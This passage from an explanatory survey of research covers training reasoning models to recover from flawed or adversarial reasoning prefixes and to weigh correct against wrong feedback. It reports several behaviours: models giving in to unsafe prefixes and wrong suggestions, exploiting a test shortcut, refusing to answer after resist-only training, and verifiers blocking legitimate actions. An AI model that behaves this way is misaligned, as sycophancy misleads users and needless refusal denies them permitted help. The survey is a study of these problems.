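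Peng and colleagues describe total output length as comparable with and without RECAP. Averaged over their nine benchmarks, RECAP's 14B model wrote about 3% more than the version trained with the reward alone, but the long AIME solutions dominate that average. On ordinary StrongREJECT requests, its output was about 50% longer (554 tokens versus 371), mostly because its final replies were longer. Its reasoning was 18% longer on those requests and 20% shorter on GSM8K.

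### The share, length and source of the flawed text

Peng and colleagues tested these choices on the 8B model, using only the harmful and harmless requests and giving flawed starts only to the harmful ones.

| Harmful requests with a flawed start | Safe after a flawed start | Safe on WildJailbreak | Helpful on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.5% | 69.2% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 67.2% | 96.0% |
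| 50% | 96.5% | 79.3% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 96.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 80.4% | 89.8% |

A share of 25% produced most of the gain on flawed starts, but the WildJailbreak score improved only with a larger share. At 100%, the model never practised starting its own reasoning about a harmful request, which may be why its WildJailbreak score fell again. The researchers chose 50% as a compromise between safety and helpfulness.

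Lengthening the flawed start from 100 to 500 words raised the share of safe replies after a flawed start from 93.0% to 98.4%. At 700 words, that share fell slightly, and the share of helpful replies on XSTest dropped from 91.2% to 86.8%.

The source of the text made the biggest difference. When the researchers trained the model with safe traces as starts instead of unsafe ones, it gave safe replies after a flawed start only 57.8% of the time, compared with 96.8% after training with unsafe starts and 82.4% after training with no supplied starts. The model trained on safe starts also did worse when given no start, scoring 71.9% compared with 97.4% for the model trained without supplied starts. It could earn the reward by continuing good reasoning it hadn't produced, so it apparently learned to rely on whatever start it received. This fits the earlier calculation for AIPO, in which a model learns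 how reliable outside text was during training.

RECAP has the opposite risk. Every start it supplies in training is wrong, so the model could learn to distrust any supplied start, or even to do the opposite. Using two kinds of flawed start prevents the model from refusing everything, but it doesn't rule out this shortcut. The models also improved on ordinary inputs, so they learned more than the shortcut, but they may have learned it too.

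Before training, starting R1-Llama-8B's reasoning with the first 200 words of a trace by R1-Qwen-32B raised its share of safe replies from 57.8% to 71.2%. Peng and colleagues don't report whether a model trained with RECAP can still benefit from such help on a task where it needs it. Giving the trained models good starts would test this directly.

### Corrupted steps in mathematics

Peng and colleagues left flawed starts in mathematics for later work, partly because it's harder there to tell which wrong traces would be useful for training. Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*. They argue that training usually rewards correct answers only in clean contexts, so it never directly teaches a model when to distrust what is already in its context.

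The RECAP paper tested how models respond to flawed reasoning, using GSM8K questions that a model had answered correctly four times out of four. It cut off one of that model's correct traces and had GPT-5 introduce an error into the next passage. The four models tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, then answered only 12% to 15% of the questions correctly.

One of them, DeepScaleR, is R1-Qwen-1.5B after further accuracy training. In Li and Goyal's test, that training had made the model much better at recovering from unrelated reasoning. Here, the two models scored 14.3% and 12.4%. Accuracy training in clean contexts may teach a model to abandon an irrelevant passage without helping it notice a false step in a relevant one.

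These starting scores are surprisingly low, however. Qwen3-4B got 13.8% of the questions right here, but about 77% in Phan and colleagues' similar test. Li and colleagues limited output to 1,024 tokens during training. If they used the same limit in their tests, models may often have run out of tokens before they could repair the error. Qwen3-4B also scored 77.2% on ordinary GSM8K questions, well below its 96% in Phan and colleagues' work. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from learning to recover in fewer tokens.

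Their remedy, Guided Adversarial Self-Play (GASP), has a single model play two roles in turn. As the polluter, it rewrites a short passage of a correct trace and earns a reward if the final answer is wrong. As the agent, it continues from the altered trace and earns a reward if the answer is right. As the agent improves, the polluter has to introduce errors that are harder to catch.

At first, the agent recovers so rarely that accuracy rewards teach it little. If it recovers with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in a group of *G* attempts is

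1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*

With *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 8% in a group of eight and 47% in the groups of 64 that Li and colleagues used. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group without a success, so they added a second source of training. They show the model both the original and the altered passage, ask it for a repair of one to four sentences, and train it to write that repair when it sees only the altered version.

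| Model | Before training | Accuracy reward with corrupted traces | With repairs by GPT-5 | With the model's own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% |

Rewarding accuracy on corrupted traces roughly tripled recovery, but the models still failed more than half the time. Showing them how to repair an error helped more. Examples of their own repairs worked much better than examples of GPT-5's, which Li and colleagues attribute to a model's own wording being closer to what it would write anyway. They didn't train a version on clean traces for equally long, as Peng and colleagues did, so the gain in the second column could partly come from the extra training.

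The quality of the errors mattered too. When the polluter didn't learn, Qwen3-8B recovered on only 40.2% of the full GSM8K set, compared with 85.7% for the complete method. With GPT-5 as the polluter, it recovered on 83.0%. The errors therefore need to be challenging, but they don't have to come from a model that learns alongside the agent.

The training raised the models' scores on ordinary GSM8K questions by 4.5 to 11.6 points, and it didn't make them ignore accurate criticism. When the researchers showed the models their own wrong solutions and said the solutions were incorrect, the models fixed 6.1% to 10.7% of them, up from 0.2% to 4.2% before training. This improvement is small compared with their near-perfect recovery from inserted errors.

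### Wrong answers suggested by a user

One test in *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary feedback. A user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, but does so before the model has answered. Nam and colleagues trained three small models with an accuracy reward, with and without wrong answers planted in the training prompts. None is a reasoning model in the sense used here. The table shows accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, when the user's suggestion is wrong.

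| Model | Before training | Accuracy reward alone | With planted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.6% | 14.4% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.3% | 93.0% | 94.5% |

Accuracy training alone made Qwen2.5-3B far easier to mislead. It didn't have this effect on the other two models, and Qwen2.5-3B lost only about three points when the wrong answers appeared as its own earlier replies. The effect on Qwen2.5-3B may be due more to the particular training run than to accuracy rewards, but it's a clear counterexample to the idea that rewarding accuracy reliably teaches a model to discount bad suggestions.

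Training on planted errors raised average accuracy under wrong suggestions from 33% to 52% across six sets of questions and three models. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder set covering many subjects, Qwen3-4B scored 56.5% after this training, compared with 60.3% with the accuracy reward alone.

The test also allows a shortcut. Because the suggested option is always wrong, a model can improve its score by ruling that option out without judging it. On a question with four options, this alone would raise the success rate of a random guess from 25% to 33%. Including some correct suggestions would show whether a model does this, but the test has none. Nam and colleagues also found that the training didn't necessarily help models correct themselves over several attempts.

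### Whose mistakes to train on

RECAP doesn't test mistaken critiques of correct answers, which can go wrong in many more ways than its two kinds of flawed start. Whether the resistance it trains would extend to such critiques probably depends on how similar their errors are to those in training.

Developers disagree about where those errors should come from. *DenoiseRL* (2026) uses wrong reasoning from a weaker model and adjusts the length of that reasoning to how often the model being trained recovers. In its experiments, this worked better than random noise or the trained model's own errors. *Self-ReSET* (2026) instead saves unsafe openings that the model produced itself and makes it start again from them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) puts a single calculation or reasoning error into the first step and mixes these traces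 with clean ones, so the model also gets some starts that it should trust. Artificial errors don't always help, as the title of *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) shows.

*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses a demanding test of recovery, which cuts off a model's own wrong solutions at nine points, from 10% to 90% of their length, and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. The solutions come from 131 mathematics problems that the model sometimes solves. Running this test on models trained with RECAP or GASP would show whether they can recover from mistakes they are prone to make. They might not do well, since GASP's models fixed at most 10.7% of their own wrong solutions even when told the solutions were wrong.

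## The opposite error: models that ignore correct feedback

RECAP and GASP make a model harder to mislead, but a model that discounts the text it is given can also fail to apply corrections it needs. Several teams have measured this failure by giving models feedback that is almost always correct.

### Ten rounds of good advice

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave the critic nearly everything it needed to be right:

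1. A solver answers a question.
2. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini reads the correct answer, the full solution where the dataset has one, and all earlier attempts. It then explains the mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masks the answer if it slips through.
3. The solver sees its earlier attempts with the comments on them and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

The exchange ends once a solver answers correctly, so harmful flips can't occur and accuracy can't fall. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking. Only Claude with extended thinking is a reasoning model as defined here, and it dates from early 2025. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, trivia, general knowledge and two kinds of five-digit multiplication.

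Jiang and colleagues compared each solver with a target, the accuracy it would reach if it used all the feedback successfully. Every solver levelled off below its target, usually after two to four rounds of quick improvement. Even the best were 15–25% short on AIME 2024 and 3–8% short on GPQA. Claude with extended thinking started well ahead of the others on AIME, at about 50%, but also levelled off. Both Claude versions were nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication, but no solver got above 20% when multiplying by the rules of base 16.

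A solver can fail to use good advice because the problem is too hard for it, which also limits Li and Goyal's guidability scores. On GPQA's multiple-choice questions, however, Llama 4 Maverick still had about 14% unsolved after ten rounds of being told only that its answers were wrong. Lack of knowledge can't explain those failures, because each question has four options and a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. With GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, the unsolved share fell to 3.5%.

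Jiang and colleagues had o4-mini classify the remaining errors by cause. The table shows the share it attributed to resistance, meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver didn't use it.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the other errors came from poor feedback, which GPT-4.1 mini sometimes gave even though it had the answer. Two people checked a sample of 50 errors per task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

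These shares probably overstate stubbornness. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 100% figures are based on a handful of cases. The classifier's instructions listed six causes, including that the problem was beyond the model's knowledge, but the published results include only three. If problems that were too hard were counted as resistance, some of the reported resistance is inability.

One of the paper's examples of resistance is also debatable. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The feedback was to look for the cereal that researchers had targeted first, and Scout chose wheat again. Wheat is at least a defensible answer, and the feedback included no fact against it. The solver's prompt didn't mention that the critic could see the correct answer, so Scout had no special reason to defer.

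Jiang and colleagues tested four possible causes of resistance, and none held up:

- *Confidence*: solvers that gave their first output a higher probability were no less likely to reach the right answer.
- *Familiarity*: resistance didn't depend on how well known the people and things in a question were, judged by Wikipedia page views.
- *Complexity*: problems that needed more reasoning steps didn't produce noticeably more resistance.
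- *The questions themselves*: different solvers got stuck on different questions.

The last result is also evidence against faulty questions being the main explanation, since they should make every solver fail. The confidence test is weaker evidence because it averages confidence over all the words in a response, and a model can be confident in its wording but unsure of its answer.

Raising the randomness of the solver's output from round to round barely helped. Drawing 25 answers each time and discarding any that the solver had already tried helped more, but the two Llama 4 models still missed their targets.

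### Correct solutions that models throw away

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, gave models the answer, so a model only had to recognise a correct solution and copy the result. They tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 70 billion parameters, on AIME 2024. They cut each model's trace wherever it wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively", inserted the full correct solution as if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

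The models often doubted the correct solution, wrote thousands more tokens and sometimes settled on a wrong answer. On one problem, none of the three models ever reached the right answer confidently. In another case, a model accepted the correct result of 315 only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, citing the time available. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues only twice saw a model come to accept the solution consistently.

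The paper shows that the models sometimes rejected the solution, but doesn't report how often they did so overall. Some of the extra tokens may have gone to sensible checking, since the solution looked like another of the model's own unproven attempts. The paper attributes the rejections to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. However, two of the three models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the test included no versions of the models without such training for comparison.

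DeepScaleR's accuracy training had taught it to leave irrelevant text behind in Li and Goyal's test, but evidently not to recognise text worth keeping.

### Training a model to take advice

Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found similar difficulties in four 2025 models: GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models. A teacher with access to the correct answer or the hidden test results commented on each wrong attempt at hard problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. The teacher revealed the solution in about 0.3% of cases. After several turns, all four models still left many problems unsolved. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even on a mathematics set where their first answers were about equally accurate, so using feedback seems to be a partly separate skill from solving problems alone.

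In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work out how the solution of an equation behaves far from the origin. It wrongly assumed that the solution shrinks to zero. The teacher pointed out this mistake, but Flash rejected the correction in its reasoning and repeated its answer. After a second, more detailed correction, it gave the same answer without writing any reasoning.

Klissarov and colleagues at Google DeepMind then trained Flash on such conversations. The reward was 1 if the model reached the right answer within the allowed number of turns and 0 otherwise, so it did not separately reward taking advice. They trained a comparison version with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers. Both versions trained only on mathematics, and the table shows their accuracy on other tasks with a teacher's help.

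| Task | Flash before training | Single-answer training | Training with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |
| Average | 31.9% | 31.9% | 38.9% |

Two-thirds of the average gain comes from Linguini, but the model improved on all three tasks, while single-answer training made almost no difference.

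This result fits the earlier calculation for AIPO. The teacher gave feedback only after a wrong answer and was nearly always right, so following that feedback was the best way to earn the reward. An accuracy reward therefore trained this model to give feedback more weight, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues expect from Think-with-Me's accuracy term.

In this training, as in "Try again" training, Flash was never challenged on a right answer. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether the method could encourage sycophancy but didn't test it. A simple test would be to send the trained model comments from the same teacher after correct answers.

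### Resisting and accepting in the same training

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had already argued that training should cover both sides. They built their training data from debates between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about trivia questions:

1. Each model answers the question without seeing the other's answer.
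2. The models take turns trying to persuade each other. At each turn, the software collects several replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic or emotion, or to be receptive or resistant. The debate branches into a tree.
3. Each reply earns a point if its answer is correct, plus all the points of the replies that follow from it.
4. The researchers pair replies to the same message that give different answers, and training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely.

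A reply such as "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to correct answers later. In some pairs the preferred reply resists persuasion, and in others it accepts it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained one version of each model only on the first kind of pair, one only on the second, and one on an equal mix. They call training on the mix Persuasion-Balanced Training.

In the debates used to test the models, half the challenges attacked a right answer and half corrected a wrong one. Each cell below shows the share of right answers kept, then, after the slash, the share of wrong answers corrected.

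| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% / 65.6% | 27.1% / 59.2% | 54.5% / 61.5% |
| Accept only | 20.9% / 62.6% | 27.6% / 57.4% | 41.7% / 66.2% |
| Resist only | 64.7% / 22.4% | 54.7% / 19.4% | 50.7% / 13.7% |
| Balanced | 53.0% / 59.2% | 61.7% / 60.2% | 80.4% / 68.7% |

Training models only to resist wrong feedback lowered every model's correction rate by 40 to 48 points. The two smaller models became much better at resisting wrong feedback, but the 70B model did not, apparently because some of its training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions.

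The paper says that training only to accept has the opposite effect, but this is clear only for the 70B model, which corrected more wrong answers but also abandoned more right ones. Its results varied a lot between the three training runs. The two smaller models hardly changed, perhaps because they already changed their answers so often.

Balanced training raised the average of the two rates by 11 to 18 points. The Llama models trained this way kept far more right answers and corrected at least as many wrong ones.

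When an adversary argued for false claims, the resist-only model did best, adopting 15.1% of them, compared with 22.7% for the balanced version, 60.8% for the untrained 70B model and 85.8% for the accept-only version. But the resist-only model was the worst of the four when some of the challenges were right, so testing resistance alone would have led to a different choice of best model.

The balanced model seems to decide by comparing how plausible the two answers are. Using only the probabilities that the 8B version gave its own answer and the proposed one, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with 95.9% accuracy whether it would switch. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. This rule is sensible if the model has some knowledge of the subject, but it helps little when the model gives its own wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

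Later work uses reinforcement learning to train models both to resist wrong feedback and to accept correct feedback. ReCrit, for instance, gives a separate reward for correcting a wrong answer. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* suggests the same problem seen in models trained only to resist feedback, which also resisted correct feedback.

### What correct feedback is worth

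How much a model loses by ignoring correct feedback depends on how many errors it would find without help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) measured this using o3's responses to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash planted four kinds of error in each response, such as a reversed condition or a missing detail, and wrote comments like those a user might send. Two models then revised the responses with and without a comment.

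| Responses | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The gain ranges from 9 to 35 percentage points, and the weaker model gains more in both settings. (In another table in the paper, Qwen3-8B goes from 49.2% to 80.8% on planted errors, a gain of 32 points.) Both versions included a request to improve the response, so the difference shows what the comment added.

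The planted errors provide better evidence than the real conversations. People who checked the automatic verdicts agreed with them closely on the planted errors (kappa 0.81) but much less on the real conversations (0.24). In the real conversations, a revision also counted as successful if it addressed the user's comment, even if the comment was wrong, which favours the version given the comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also removed about half of the user comments for expressing personal preferences.

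Vague feedback helped less than detailed feedback, but it still helped. A comment that explained how to fix the planted error raised Qwen3-8B's success rate by 32 points. Pointing out the problem without a solution raised it by 17 points, and saying only that something was wrong raised it by 10. For Gemini 3 Flash, the gains were 9, 6 and 3 points. A model that ignored every bare "that's wrong" would therefore lose some of this benefit, even if it still used detailed criticism.

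The paper's main finding is that model judges often miss these gains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, the judge chose the fixed one in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. It seems to have failed to detect the correction and favoured improvements in style instead. If a developer used such a judge to set the reward, training could penalise a model for using correct feedback.

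### Making the verifier reliable instead

If feedback never raised false alarms, a model would have no reason to learn to distrust it. *interwhen* tries to make feedback reliable enough for the model to follow without special training. While the model reasons, a second copy of the model reads the trace so far and extracts facts, such as the moves in a maze, that a program can check against the rules. If the program finds a violation, the system discards the text written since that point, inserts a comment and lets the model continue. After five failed corrections, it returns "No solution" instead of an unverified answer.

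The first comment in each trace produced most of the 32.6-point rise on mazes described earlier, raising the probability of a correct answer from 40% to 88%. With these comments, accuracy on the mazes was 97.9%, compared with 88.8% when the same verifiers checked only the final answer. Many of the errors were visible only in the steps, and the final check apparently never rejected an answer, since it used no more tokens than the model alone.

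The paper also works out when such feedback helps despite occasional mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that reasoning which is correct so far stays correct at the next step, and *b* the chance that reasoning which has gone wrong recovers. If both stay constant, the long-run share of steps at which the reasoning is correct is

*b*/(1 − *a* + *b*)

False alarms lower *a* if the model accepts them, and useful corrections raise *b*. Suppose a model working alone goes wrong at 5% of steps and recovers at 10% of them, and is then paired with a verifier that catches 90% of errors.

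| Invented case | *a* | *b* | Long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.95 | 0.10 | 67% |
| No false alarms; the model repairs 80% of the errors it hears about | 0.95 | 0.73 | 94% |
| False alarms at half of all correct steps; the model gives in to 80% of them | 0.575 | 0.73 | 63% |
| The same false alarms; the model discounts all feedback and repairs only 20% of errors | 0.95 | 0.19 | 79% |

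Discounting feedback from the unreliable verifier raises the share from 63% to 79%. A model that learned this habit and kept it with the reliable verifier would lower the share from 94% to 79%.

*interwhen*'s guarantee for reasoning of any length similarly requires either that the verifier never raises a false alarm or that a false alarm does no more harm to correct reasoning than leaving the model alone would. If false alarms are likely, *interwhen* suggests milder wording, such as asking the model to consider a suggestion if appropriate. That fits Chang and Geng's finding that critiques did less damage when they didn't assert that the answer was wrong.

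The first condition requires rules that a program can check and facts that the system can extract accurately. Mazes, logic puzzles, arithmetic games and code all qualify. In about 12,000 maze states, the system extracted the facts incorrectly five times. Some office work also qualifies, such as issuing refunds under a rule that a shop may refund a cancelled order only to the original payment method. A language model can turn such a written policy into checking programs. One version of this method also produces a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, that each program matches its formal specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the policy's intended meaning.

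Even then, the policy may be incomplete. On customer-service tasks for a telephone company, Qwen3-30B scored 32.2% without the system and 42.1% with verifiers written from the policy alone. Rules learned from examples of the model's attempts raised the score to 71.1%, and checks based on each customer's request raised it to 87.7%. One learned rule required adding exactly 2 GB of data, though the policy allowed any amount up to 2 GB. If the examples came from the test tasks, part of the improvement may come from fitting the verifiers to those tasks.

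Vague rules are harder still. One safety test's guidance included warnings such as not to use tools before obtaining the necessary information. Verifiers written from this guidance raised the safety score from 48.8% to 58.3%, but they also blocked some legitimate actions, which made the model less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely. In such cases, the model again needs a way to tell a justified objection from a false alarm.
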